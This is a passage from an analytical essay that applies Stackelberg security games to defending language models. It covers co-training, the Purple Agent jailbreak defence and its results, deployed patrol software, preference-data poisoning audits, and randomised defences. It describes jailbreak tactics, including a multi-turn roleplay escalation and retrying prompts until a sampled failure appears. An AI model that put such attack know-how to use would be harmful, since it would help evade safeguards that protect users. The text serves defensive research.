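For a commitment to hold, the leader has to stick to its strategy after the follower responds, and the follower has to be able to find out what the strategy is. A model with downloadable weights meets both conditions almost completely, because the developer can't recall the copies and attackers can test them in private. With a hosted model, the developer can change the model at any time, and attackers have to learn about it from the service's replies.

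Attackers only need to learn what works, so they don't need to know the developer's payoffs. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* counts this as an advantage of Stackelberg equilibrium over Nash equilibrium, where an attacker who can't observe the defender has to use the defender's payoffs to work out its strategy. The developer has the harder task because it needs to know the attacker's payoffs to predict the response.

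An attacker may still need many queries to learn what works. Suppose an attacker in the two-check game tries each family n times and then sticks with whichever succeeded more often. At c = 0.51 the success rates differ by only 0.02, so the attacker needs about 3,400 tries of each family to have a 95% chance of picking B. At c = 0.6 about 33 are enough. After 33 tries of each, the average loss from later attacks is about 0.93 at c = 0.51, because the attacker often settles on A by mistake, and about 0.63 at c = 0.6. A developer that wants to steer attackers who make few queries should therefore make the difference between its defences obvious, even though this slightly increases its loss against a perfectly informed attacker.

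Secret filters weaken commitment if they make results harder for the attacker to interpret. A filter that blocks a reply at once is part of the policy the attacker observes, even if the developer hasn't announced it. But if the service quietly flags an account and suspends it a week later, the attacker can't tell which prompt caused the suspension. Keeping the policy secret doesn't necessarily help the developer. In the two-check game, the developer loses less when the attacker knows c than when both sides play the Nash equilibrium. The developer must still keep secret which check it will run on the next request, because an attacker who knew that would send a prompt from the other family.

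Retraining can undo the commitment. At c = 0.51 the service's logs fill up with B attacks, and a developer that retrains on recent incidents will conclude that it should check only for B. Attackers then switch to A, and each attack causes a loss of 3. Attackers who expect such retraining have no reason to treat c as fixed, so Nash equilibrium becomes the more natural description. But if the developer can fix the response to one prompt without making any other response worse, the fix helps however attackers react.

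A developer can instead commit to the process of retraining. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) describe a leader that pays for two capabilities before the attacker decides how hard to search. Proactive discovery finds weaknesses before attackers use them, and reactive repair reduces how long a successful attack keeps working. Both lower the attacker's expected return. Majumdar and Chavan work out the cheapest combination that deters the attacker, and when the defender should pay for both capabilities, only one, or neither. Their numerical experiments show that faster repair can shorten compromises without making them less likely, so a count of successful attacks would understate its benefit.

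Their account of repeated testing and repair assumes that protection survives later updates, but co-trained defenders sometimes lose their resistance to earlier attacks. A promise to keep retraining is a weaker commitment if each new version may bring back old weaknesses.

### Which side leads

The advantage of commitment comes from having the second player observe the first player's whole policy, including the probabilities of messages the first player didn't send. Moving first doesn't by itself make a player a leader in this sense. In *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025), which applies its framework to spearphishing, the sender of the message leads and the recipient follows. The attacker also moves first in Wen and colleagues' game. In both games, the second player sees one message but not the policy that produced it.

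In the two-check game, if the attacker could visibly commit to sending A slightly more than a quarter of the time, the service would respond by always checking for A, and every B attack would succeed.

| Who commits | Probability of checking for A | Share of A attacks | Developer's loss | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (Nash) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Developer | just above 0.5 | 0 | about 0.5 | about 50% |
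| Attacker | 1 | just above 0.25 | about 0.75 | about 75% |

Real attackers rarely publish their plans, so the last row is unlikely to apply after release. It is more plausible during training, if the developer freezes the attacker and trains the defender to a best response.

Han and Zhu have the defender commit first, but commitment can achieve little under their payoffs. A jailbreak is worth 1 to the attacker and −1 to the defender, and every other outcome is worth 0 to both. The game is therefore zero-sum, and blocking every prompt is optimal for the defender.

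The framework is more useful for looking ahead in a conversation. In their example, a user asks the model to play a character called ExplodoBot3000. The model declines and offers a safer tip, and the user then asks how ExplodoBot might explain smoke. The redirection looked harmless but made a jailbreak possible two turns later. At their equilibrium, the defender picks each reply by working backwards from the end of the conversation, assuming the attacker will choose the best next prompt.

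No one can work backwards through every possible conversation, so Han and Zhu use a *local ε-equilibrium* instead. It requires that, after a safe exchange, prompts similar to the current one have an average success rate of at most ε. This is much weaker than a Stackelberg condition, because an attacker looks for the best nearby prompt, while the condition limits only the average. If one of 100 similar prompts always works and the rest never do, the average is 0.01, and the condition holds with ε = 0.01 even though the attacker can always succeed with that one prompt.

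Their defence, the Purple Agent, searches for attacks with a method from robot motion planning. It samples a new prompt, finds the most similar prompt already in its search tree, and writes one that lies between the two. It stores each prompt that causes a jailbreak, in the real conversation or in simulation, and then blocks anything very close to it in meaning. Han and Zhu tested it with a search that favours promising lines of attack. Each figure below is an average over five runs.

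| Model | Queries | Jailbreaks, undefended | Jailbreaks, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 200 | 79.0 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 46.4 | 17.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 36.0 | 23.4 |
| Qwen-Plus | 100 | 31.0 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 | 33.8 | 27.2 |

The defence clearly helps, but 39 jailbreaks in 200 queries is far from an equilibrium with none. Han and Zhu infer from the small number of blocks that the defence is precise, but a count taken during attacks can't show how often it would block ordinary users. The blocklist also grows in response to successful attacks, so the defender's only fixed commitment is the rule for adding to the list.

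### Why alternating updates miss the leader's optimum

Co-training may look like a way to compute a Stackelberg equilibrium, since the attacker keeps responding to the defender. But the usual defender update leaves out the feature that makes the defender a leader. Write ρ*(π) for the attacker's best response to π. If everything varies smoothly, the effect of a small change in π on the leader's reward is

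dU_D/dπ = ∂U_D/∂π + (∂U_D/∂ρ)(dρ*/dπ).

The term ∂U_D/∂π is the effect of changing the defender while the attacker stays fixed. The product after it is the effect of the attacker's reaction. A method that freezes the attacker during the defender's turn, as MAGIC does, uses only ∂U_D/∂π.

Leaving out the product does no harm in a zero-sum game if the attacker has fully adapted. The attacker is then already doing as much damage as it can, so a small change in its policy has no first-order effect on U_D, and the product is zero. MAGIC's rewards are nearly zero-sum, so the omission does little harm there. In a general-sum game, the omission can change the result.

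The two-check game with the equal-value attacker shows the difference. Suppose the attacker best-responds perfectly before every defender update, and the defender moves c in proportion to the slope of its loss. With a step size of 0.01, a B attack lowers c by 0.01 and an A attack raises it by 0.03. Starting from 0.505, c falls to 0.495, rises to 0.525, and returns through 0.515 to 0.505. The attacker sends A in one round out of four, as at the Nash equilibrium, and the average loss is 0.765. A leader that stayed at 0.505 would lose 0.505 every round. The loss after release also depends on when training stops, because a developer that released the model at c = 0.495 would lose 1.515 per attack.

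Smaller steps would bring the average loss down to 0.75, the Nash value, but no lower. At c = 0.505, the update is computed against B attacks and reduces c, because it does not account for the switch to A that follows. Alternating updates do even worse in the two-by-two game at the start of this section. Top gives the leader a higher payoff than Bottom against any frozen follower, so the updates drive the leader to Top and a payoff of 1, and never reach the mix that yields 2.5.

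Training against an opponent that is also learning can have other benefits. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) trains a follower to provoke disagreement within an ensemble of models, while a leader learns to resist. On 541 prompts with checkable instructions, the follower met all the instructions in 35.1% of cases by the more lenient of two scoring rules, compared with 28.3% for a follower trained against a fixed leader. This suggests that an adapting leader kept the follower from specialising in one opponent's weaknesses. This comparison doesn't test whether the leader learned to anticipate the follower. That would require comparing the leader's results with those of a leader that ignored the follower's reaction.

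A developer can account for the attacker's reaction by training several candidate defenders, training a fresh attacker against each one, and releasing the candidate that loses least to its own attacker. In the two-check game, candidates at c = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.75 would lose 1.8, 0.6 and 0.75, so the developer would release the one at 0.6. This requires a full attacker training run for every candidate, and the ranking can be wrong if one of those attackers fails to find its best response.

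## What deployed security games showed

Since 2007, several US security agencies have scheduled patrols by committing to a Stackelberg strategy computed by software. Milind Tambe's research group, then at the University of Southern California, developed the systems with the agencies, each of which had a different problem to solve.

Los Angeles airport police use the ARMOR software to decide when to run checkpoints on the roads into the airport and which terminals to patrol with bomb-sniffing dogs. They can't cover everything, and a fixed routine would show an attacker where the gaps are. People who try to randomise by hand also fall into patterns, as Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) point out in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*.

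The Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers undercover on passenger flights, began a trial of IRIS in October 2009. The difficulty was scale, because the service has to choose among tens of thousands of flights for thousands of marshals, and each marshal needs a feasible tour that ends in their home city.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) was testing GUARDS at the Pittsburgh and Los Angeles airports in 2009. The system had to choose among many different security activities. In *Security Applications*, Pita, Bellamane and colleagues describe it as a general system for any airport.

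The Coast Guard began using PROTECT in Boston in April 2011. It was testing the system in New York in 2012 and oversaw 361 ports, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Resource Allocation Modeling Through Game Theory* (2012). A boat crew can inspect a site briefly or thoroughly, so a site can be partly protected. In *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond*, Shieh, An and colleagues account for this by averaging the defender's payoffs, weighted by the chance that the inspection stops an attack. If an inspection stops half of all attacks, and the defender gets 150 for a stopped attack and −50 for a successful one, the defender's expected payoff from an attack on that site is 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 50 = 50. PROTECT was also the first of these systems to assume that the attacker makes mistakes, which it represented with the quantal response model.

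PAWS plans patrols for rangers who protect wildlife from poachers. Poaching is far more common than terrorism, so rangers have records of past attacks to learn from.

### From a list of roads to a schedule

For the airport checkpoints, Jain and colleagues go from expert knowledge to a schedule in five steps:

1. They list the targets, which are the inbound roads. The attacker chooses one road or stays away.
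2. Security experts help set four payoffs for each road: the defender's and the attacker's, with and without a checkpoint. These reflect the chance that a checkpoint catches an attacker, the damage that an attack by that road could do, and the attacker's abilities.
3. The experts describe different types of attacker and say how likely each is, for example 20% well-financed professionals and 80% amateurs.
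4. The software computes the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, which gives the probability of a checkpoint on each road.
5. It draws a schedule at random from those probabilities and presents it as a spreadsheet. Officers can require or forbid particular checkpoints and run the program again.

Suppose there are two roads, one checkpoint and one type of attacker. The payoffs for road 1 come from an illustration by Jain and colleagues, and those for road 2 are invented.

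| Road | Defender's payoff, checked / unchecked | Attacker's payoff, checked / unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 / −20 | −10 / 30 |
| 2 | 2 / −5 | −10 / 10 |

If the police check road 1 with probability c, the attacker expects 30 − 40c from road 1 and 20c − 10 from road 2. These are equal at c = 2/3. Checking road 1 less often would draw the attack there, and checking it more often would leave road 2 weaker, so 2/3 is the best commitment. Over 30 days, the police would check road 1 on about 20 days and road 2 on the rest, in random order. The defender's expected payoff is about −2.7, compared with −7.5 if the police chose a road by tossing a fair coin each day. But the attacker still expects to gain 3.3, so even the best schedule doesn't deter an attack.

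Asking experts for four payoffs per target is practical for a few roads but not for an airline timetable. In one test with 2,571 flights, it would have required 10,284 numbers. With IRIS, experts instead enter values for attributes that many flights share, and the software calculates each flight's payoffs from those. This reduced the number of entries to 114.

The people who carry out a randomised schedule also have to trust it. Coast Guard staff noticed that PROTECT had started no patrols at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in 60 days and asked whether the program was faulty. If each of 60 patrols starts at a random hour, any given hour has about an 8% chance of never coming up, so about two of the 24 hours should be missing on average. Crews also disliked an early version of PROTECT that told them which individual sites to visit, so the developers switched to larger patrol areas. Dog handlers in Los Angeles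 had also objected to detailed instructions.

### Evidence that the schedules improved

There is good evidence that the software made schedules less predictable. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that the Los Angeles police used to run one checkpoint a day, in a fixed sequence of locations that eventually repeated. ARMOR moves checkpoints during the day and gives more weight to important targets.

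Boston's patrol records show a similar change. Before PROTECT, patrols peaked on one day of the week and fell sharply on another, and the most valuable sites didn't consistently get the most visits. Afterwards, the weekly low disappeared and the more valuable areas got more visits throughout the week. The Coast Guard had also redrawn its patrol areas, so the two sets of records aren't exactly comparable.

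Jain and colleagues used simulations to compare ARMOR's dog patrols with patrols that treated every terminal alike. Averaged over four versions of the game, the defender's payoff was −1.47 with six dogs assigned uniformly at random, 1.11 with only three dogs assigned by ARMOR, and 4.41 with six dogs assigned by ARMOR. In another simulation, the attacker watched checkpoints for up to 100 days and looked for patterns. ARMOR's strategy did better than both a fixed cycle and a random schedule that never used the same road two days in a row.

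These comparisons assume that attackers have the payoffs in the model and respond optimally to them. They show that the software solves its game well, but not that the game describes real terrorists.

Taylor and colleagues checked some of the assumptions. How attackers break ties mattered little for the dog patrols, where the defender's payoff was similar whether the attacker broke ties in its favour, at random or against it. Multiplying the defender's losses from successful attacks by four left the strategy unchanged with one or three checkpoints and changed it slightly with two. This second test is easy to pass. In the two-road example, the same change would leave c at 2/3, because the attacker's payoffs alone determine where the two roads tie. If the attacker valued an unchecked road 2 at 20 instead of 10, the best c would fall to 4/7. The experts also know less about the attacker's payoffs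 than about the defender's, and Taylor and colleagues warn that changing payoffs arbitrarily can change the best schedule arbitrarily.

### Evidence about attacks and deterrence

Showing that better schedules prevented attacks is much harder. Taylor and colleagues classify the possible tests by type (mathematical analysis, simulation, laboratory study, observation of the deployed system, live trial and expert review), by accuracy and by cost. They also list possible measures, such as attacks stopped, attacks deterred, the effort an attack requires and the damage it does. No single test covers all of these. They concede that deterrence is "generally impossible to measure directly", since that would require knowing how many attacks would have happened without the patrols. Switching the system on and off on alternate days to find out would be impractical and possibly unethical.

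The best-known figures for ARMOR are the offences that police found at checkpoints. Police recorded 4 drug offences in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, its first full calendar year, about nine times the monthly rate. But a larger budget also let them start running several checkpoints at once, so the figures don't show how much of the increase came from better placement. People carrying drugs also aren't the attackers in the model, and they may not have studied the schedule.

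In Boston, the Coast Guard had no documented reports of illicit activity before PROTECT, and its crews reported more afterwards with no additional resources. The crews had also received better guidance on how to patrol, and Shieh and colleagues attribute the increase to PROTECT and the guidance together.

The Coast Guard also set up a team to assess the port from the viewpoint of attackers linked to al-Qaeda. The team judged that deterrence had improved after PROTECT, but Shieh and colleagues give no figures, and the assessment was not a count of simulated attacks that patrols stopped. Taylor and colleagues suggest live exercises at the Los Angeles airport but note that they would be costly and could endanger participants.

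Expert opinion is favourable. An assistant chief of the airport police told Congress that the airport had become safer, partly because of ARMOR, and a review by Israeli transport security specialists called it a key component of the airport's defences. The air marshal service evaluated IRIS internally and went ahead with the pilot, but didn't disclose the details. Jain and colleagues suggest that continued use by the agencies may be the most conclusive evidence. However, an agency might keep using the software because it saves hours of planning, whether or not it prevents attacks.

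### Audits of the air marshal service

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined the air marshal service several times. Its reports concern the whole service rather than IRIS, but they describe the conditions under which IRIS was used.

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009) describes a 2006 outside review that found the service's approach reasonable but recommended choosing flights less predictably. In response, the service was developing an automated tool for selecting flights, due in December 2009.

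GAO's *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2016) found that risk played only a partial role in deployment. Each year, the service divided its marshals between domestic and international flights according to its travel budget and staff numbers, without considering risk. In 2014 it chose which domestic areas to focus on using expert judgement, without a formal risk assessment. A program that schedules marshals optimally within such limits can't correct them. By 2018 the service had switched to prioritizing flights carrying passengers flagged by intelligence-based rules.

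The following year, GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) reported that the TSA had no information on how well air marshals deter attacks, although officials described deterrence as one of the marshals' main contributions. The service cost about $800 million in fiscal 2015. From 2018 to 2021, the TSA studied how attackers change their plans in response to security measures, including the effect of how visible and predictable those measures are. GAO then closed its recommendation as implemented, but doesn't report how many attacks marshals deter.

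### The claimed saving of over $100 million

Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, write that security games have saved the US government more than $100 million. The figure comes from benefit-cost studies by CREATE, a research centre at the University of Southern California that had also supported the development of ARMOR and PROTECT. Von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022) summarise these studies in *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*, giving median net benefits of $529.8 million for IRIS, $35.5 million for PROTECT and $29.0 million for ARMOR. ARMOR and PROTECT together come to $64.5 million, so the total exceeds $100 million only when IRIS is included.

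ARMOR's figure is mostly an estimate of savings on staff. Maya (2019), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Tools, Technologies, and Knowledge Products (TTKPs)*, assumes that ARMOR let the airport use two teams instead of four for ten years. That saving accounts for about 95% of the estimated benefit, and drug and weapon seizures make up the rest. The estimate excludes any value from preventing a terrorist attack. It is hard to reconcile with Taylor and colleagues' account, in which the police received a larger budget and ran more checkpoints after ARMOR was introduced. The saving may be relative to what the same level of security would have cost without ARMOR, rather than a reduction in what the airport actually spent.

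PROTECT's figure is an estimate of reduced vulnerability at the same cost, and four of the ten years it covers were still in the future.

The key analysis of IRIS, which accounts for most of the total, is Farrow and von Winterfeldt's *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies* (2020). They argue that, given a "rationality assumption", a relative increase in security can be valued without knowing how secure flights were to begin with. Presumably the assumption is that the government's existing spending on security was worth its cost. They also acknowledge large uncertainties about how much the risk fell. Writers at the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours smaller government, have repeatedly concluded that air marshals don't reduce risk enough to justify their cost. If they are right, scheduling the marshals better would be worth much less than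 $529.8 million.

The agencies' records show that the software for the three systems cost about $3.5 million. The benefits of "over $100 million" are inferred from models, so the figure is better read as an estimate than as a measured saving.

### A proposal for AI safety

Kim, Tambe and colleagues propose using security games at three points in a language model's lifecycle. Their paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments.

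The first use is auditing training data. Developers often pay people to compare a model's answers, then train the model on their preferences. A malicious contributor could submit false preferences, and Kim and colleagues cite research in which corrupting 1–5% of the preference data noticeably changed a model's behaviour. The developer would commit to a randomised plan for checking contributions, and the attacker would choose which data to corrupt. The payoffs would depend on how much harm each corrupted item causes, which is hard to estimate when the data are noisy, contributors collude and the dataset keeps changing. Attackers would also see only part of the auditing plan, so the usual Stackelberg assumption that they know the whole plan would be too pessimistic.

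The second is assigning evaluators. Coding errors might be frequent but minor, and medical errors rare but serious. The game would divide human reviewers and weaker models among such areas, and the reviewers would then red-team their own areas. Kim and colleagues say that the payoffs should reflect rare disasters rather than average error, that different reviewers miss different things, and that many tasks combine several skills and so don't form separate targets. There is also little data on how attackers behave.

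The third is deciding which model handles which task when a company runs several models with different costs and abilities. The attacker would look for tasks assigned to a weak model. The company would have to decide in real time, often before anyone knows how risky each model is at each task. Kim and colleagues also note that, unlike earlier security games, this one has no well-defined list of targets. The range of tasks is open-ended, and some failures appear only when models interact.

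Data auditing is the closest to a patrol problem. A contributor chooses which items to corrupt, a check can catch the corruption, and the developer can dismiss the culprit. Evaluation differs because a patrol can stop an attack by being there, whereas finding a weakness protects nobody until the developer fixes it. Kim and colleagues also treat "nature" as an attacker that represents the worst failures that could occur. But accidental failures don't move to wherever evaluators are absent, so planning as if they did could waste effort on unlikely cases.

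### Patrols and language models compared

The differences are larger when the defender is the language model itself.

| Feature | Patrols against terrorism | Defending a released model |
|---|---|---|
| List of targets | Roads, terminals, flights or port sites | No complete list of harmful prompts |
| Scarce resource | Officers, dogs and boats | Model capacity, and knowledge of the user's intent |
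| Cost of a failed attack | Arrest or death | Usually a refusal, sometimes a suspended account |
| Number of attempts | Very few | Often as many as the attacker wants |
| Source of payoffs | Expert estimates | Scores from a judge |
| Data on attacks | Almost none | Plentiful from training, with more from use |

How well a partial defence deters attackers depends on what they lose when an attack fails. If an attacker gains g from success and loses k from failure, a defence that stops a share p of attacks deters the attacker when p is at least g/(g + k). With g = 1 and k = 9, stopping 10% of attacks is enough. If the attacker loses only the time it takes to write another prompt, say k = 0.01, the defence has to stop 99%. Unlimited retries weaken a randomised defence further, as the next section explains.

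ARMOR's equilibrium covers every road into the airport because experts could list them all. No such list exists for the prompts people could send to a language model, so an equilibrium found by co-training covers only the prompts that training reaches.

Language model developers can get better data on their defenses than physical security agencies can. Taylor and colleagues contrast physical security with fraud detection, where attacks are frequent, people can often tell afterwards which decisions were wrong, and a company can test several strategies on the same live data. Defending a language model is much more like fraud detection. Unlike an airport, a developer can safely attack two versions of a model with identical methods, repeat the test thousands of times, and remove one safeguard to see what changes.

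### Which lessons transfer

For co-training, the main lessons are about checking a game's assumptions. Experience with ARMOR suggests varying the attacker's payoffs as well as the defender's. A developer could retrain the attacker with a different judge or goal, then test whether the defender still resists it. Because developers can run controlled tests, they have less reason than the police to rely on expert approval, or on a count of blocked attacks that may have risen for other reasons.

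Deterrence is hard to measure even with good logs, because people who decide not to attack a model leave no prompts. Some of them will use a competitor's model instead. Taylor and colleagues count an attack that moves elsewhere as a success for the Los Angeles airport, since ARMOR is meant to protect that airport. A developer could make the same argument, but the public would be no safer if the other model gave the attacker the same help.

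The coverage probabilities are useful mainly for allocating red-team effort. A developer can list areas such as cyberattacks, fraud and biological weapons, estimate the harm from a failure in each, and divide a limited number of testers among them. Using shared attributes, as IRIS did, could keep the number of estimates manageable. The boat crews' complaints suggest assigning testers to an area and letting them choose their own prompts.

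Such a plan needs randomness only if someone could exploit a predictable one. A dishonest data contributor might, and so might a product team that prepares only for the tests it expects. Weaknesses in a finished model don't change in response to where testers look, so a fixed division of effort can work just as well for testing one. The air marshal audits also suggest reviewing how the developer defined the areas and divided the budget between them, because even an optimal schedule would send no testers to an unlisted area.

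## Mixed strategies: when a randomised defence helps

A defender that can't guard against every attack should randomise unevenly, giving more protection against the attacks that would do the most damage. This is why the best probability in the zero-sum two-check game is c = 3/4 rather than 1/2.

The best defence may never check for some threats. Suppose a third family, C, does the developer 0.5 damage per success, and the service has a check for it but can still run only one check per request. The service should never check for C, because even an unchecked C attack does less damage than the 0.75 that an attacker can already expect from A or B, and every check for C would replace a check for a more damaging attack.

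An attacker who learns that c = 3/4 gains nothing, because the loss is 0.75 whichever family the attacker sends. A repeating schedule that checks for A on three requests and for B on the fourth also checks for A three-quarters of the time, but an attacker who spots the cycle can send three B attacks and then an A attack. All four succeed, and the average loss doubles to 1.5. A random number generator with a guessable starting value has the same weakness. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) makes the corresponding assumption for image classifiers, that the attacker knows everything about the defence except how each random draw comes out.

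### Where the randomness comes from

Sampling makes a language model's answers more natural but doesn't defend it, because someone who keeps sending the same prompt will eventually get a rare failure. If a prompt draws an unsafe answer 20% of the time, sending it ten times has an 89% chance of drawing at least one. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) therefore tests models by sending each unaltered request repeatedly at an ordinary sampling setting, instead of relying only on a setting that always produces the same answer.

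A service can also pick a check, a filter or a whole model at random for each request, as c describes in the two-check game. This can help because the attacker has to choose a prompt without knowing which one will receive it.

Developers may also train the attacker against a variety of defenders, as with GPT-Red, so that it can't specialise in one of them. This can improve what the attacker learns, but if the developer then deploys a single model, it doesn't make outsiders any less certain which model they face.

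### The case for randomised classifiers

The main theory of randomised defences concerns image classifiers. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui et al., 2020) studies a zero-sum game with two possible labels. The attacker can move each image by up to a fixed distance, and incurs a small penalty based on either how many images it alters or how far it moves them. The penalty rules out a trivial equilibrium in which the attacker alters images even when this achieves nothing.

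This game provably has no Nash equilibrium if neither side randomises. The attacker alters only images that it can push across the classifier's boundary, which removes one kind of image from a strip beside the boundary. The classifier then does better by relabelling the strip, after which the old attack is no longer the best one. Each side keeps changing its strategy in response to the other, as in the two-check game.

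Their other theorem is that a mixture of two classifiers can beat any deterministic classifier. The defender finds the best attack on the original classifier and adds a second classifier that is a best response to that attack. In a small example, eight attacks succeed against the original classifier and seven succeed after adversarial training. Against an even mixture, two of the original eight always succeed, while the other six and three new ones succeed half the time, so an average of 6.5 attacks succeed.

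Pinot and colleagues left open whether an equilibrium exists once both sides randomise. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues settled this in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) for the case where the attacker faces no penalty and the number of labels is finite. They prove that the lowest error the classifier can guarantee equals the highest error the attacker can force, so approximate equilibria exist to any desired accuracy. An exact equilibrium exists under further conditions, for example if the defender mixes over a finite list of classifiers. The proof assumes a bounded loss, a mild continuity condition and a fixed limit on how far each image can move, and this last limit has no obvious counterpart for prompts.

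Their example uses points on a line. Half the data are blue points at 0, and the rest are red points split evenly between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier calls a point red only if it lies left of −1/2, and the other only if it lies right of 1/2. If the defender uses either classifier alone, the attacker can make it misclassify every point. If the defender chooses between them by coin toss, the attacker has to push each blue point left or right, which fools only one of the two. Blue points are then misclassified half the time, and the total error falls from 1 to 3/4.

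### When a fixed classifier does as well

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that, with two labels and no penalty on the attacker, for any randomised classifier there is a deterministic one that does at least as well. Their deterministic classifier answers "red" wherever the mixture's probability of answering "red" exceeds a threshold. In the example on the line, a threshold of one half or more gives a classifier that labels every point blue. Whatever the attacker does, this classifier is right about every blue point and wrong about every red one, so its error is 1/2, below the mixture's 3/4. The coin toss therefore helps only a defender limited to the two original classifiers. Pinot and colleagues' theorem doesn't conflict with this result, because their attacker faces a penalty.

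A filter that either blocks or allows a request is a two-label classifier. For such classifiers, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that a weighted vote among several can do at least as well as picking one at random. But a vote requires running all of them. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) therefore presents random choice, which requires running only one, as a way to save computing power.

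For a defender who does have to choose among fixed classifiers, the same analysis gives an exact formula for the benefit of mixing:

error of the mixture = average error of its members − average gap.

The gap at an image is the share of members that the attacker could fool using a different altered image for each, minus the largest share that a single altered image fools. On the line, the members' average error is 1. The gap is 1/2 at the blue points and 0 at the red ones, where the same move fools both classifiers, so the average gap is 1/4 and the mixture's error is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. Mixing in a weaker classifier raises the members' average error. If two classifiers have errors of 10% and 30% under attack, their average is 20%, so an even mixture beats the better one only if the average gap is more than 10 percentage points.

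With more than two labels, randomising can beat every deterministic classifier. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, construct cases where it significantly reduces the lowest achievable error, and identify three conditions the data must meet. Language models can give far more than two answers, so the two-label result doesn't rule out that randomising could help them.

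The measured benefits for images are less impressive. Pinot and colleagues report 55% accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training. But when *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) tested their method with an attack better suited to mixtures, accuracy fell from 60.7% under the original attack to 37.4%. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) also concludes that the reported gains give a false sense of security. These results don't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the second classifier is an exact best response, but the trained mixture was much weaker than it had seemed. Meunier and colleagues gained a little over one percentage point, and training two models took about four times as long as ordinary adversarial training.

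*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) avoids some of the difficulty by listing known attacks and defences and solving the resulting finite game with linear programming. The probabilities it assigns to the defences are optimal only against the listed attacks.

### What happens when the attacker can try again

These results concern the average error per attempt, and Gnecco Heredia and colleagues explicitly set repeated attempts aside. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly and needs only one mistake. If a randomised classifier is right with probability p on each try, it is right N times in a row with probability p^N. A classifier that reuses the same random numbers gives the same answer to the same image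 every time, so resubmitting it does not help the attacker.

They tested this on a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Accuracy fell as attempts accumulated when each attempt used fresh noise, even with 100 copies per vote, but stayed level when the noise was fixed.

In the two-check game at c = 3/4, a single A attack succeeds with probability 1/4, so at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (3/4)^10, or about 94%.

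How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Each spam message that gets through does separate harm, so the developer's loss is still 0.75 per attempt, regardless of the number of attempts. Someone who needs a dangerous recipe can stop after one success. If that success causes the developer a loss of 3, ten attempts bring the expected loss to about 2.83 per attacker.

For an attacker who stops after one success, even a single retry removes the case for randomising. Suppose the attacker sends an A attack and, if it fails, a B attack. The developer's expected loss is

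3(1 − c) + c² = 1 + (1 − c)(2 − c),

which is greater than 1 whenever c is below 1. At c = 3/4 it is about 1.31. If the service always checks for A, the attacker can succeed only with B, and the loss is exactly 1. With two or more tries, the best fixed probability is therefore c = 1. The developer gives up on stopping B attacks so that it can stop every A attack.

### Making retries harder

Retries are effective because an attacker usually loses very little when a prompt fails. The table shows how different rules change an A attacker's chance of succeeding at least once when the service draws the A check with probability 3/4.

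| Rule | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 25% |
| Three attempts | 58% |
| Ten attempts | 94% |
| Up to ten attempts, with a 50% chance of a ban after each failure | 40% |
| Certain ban after one failure, but the attacker has ten accounts | 94% |
| Check fixed for each account, ten attempts from one account | 25% |
| Check fixed for each account, one attempt from each of ten accounts | 94% |

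Unlike a limit, a penalty for each failure can stop the attacker from starting. Suppose a success is worth g to the attacker. By the same reasoning as for patrols, a penalty of more than g/3 deters A attacks, which the service stops three-quarters of the time. Deterring B attacks, which it stops only a quarter of the time, takes a penalty of more than 3g. Retries don't change these thresholds, because past failures don't affect the odds of the next try. A penalty of g/2 would therefore push an attacker who values both families equally from A to B, though B attacks do the developer less harm.

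Bans penalise an attacker's failed attempts only if new accounts are expensive or hard to get. They can also hurt innocent users, because a filter might misclassify a student's question as an attack and count it as a failed attempt.

If each account always gets the same check, an attacker who wants only A gains nothing by retrying. But an attacker who will accept either family needs just two tries, because an account that gets the A check is open to every B attack and vice versa. If the attacker tries A first, the expected loss is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5, which is worse than always checking for A.

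A service with more computing power can remove the fresh randomness. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows how to replace a randomised classifier with a majority vote over versions drawn once in advance. The number of versions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks, so squaring the number of attacks only doubles the number of versions. But the service has to run every version on each request, and the vote stops only attacks that fool fewer than half of the versions.

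Lucas and colleagues advise designers to avoid randomness where possible. They found that two of three randomised image defences were about as robust to a single attack with fixed noise as with fresh noise. The third, which cleans images with a diffusion model, was 88% accurate under attack with fresh noise and 67% accurate with one fixed pattern, but alternating between two patterns raised its accuracy to 83%.

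### How success grows with attempts on language models

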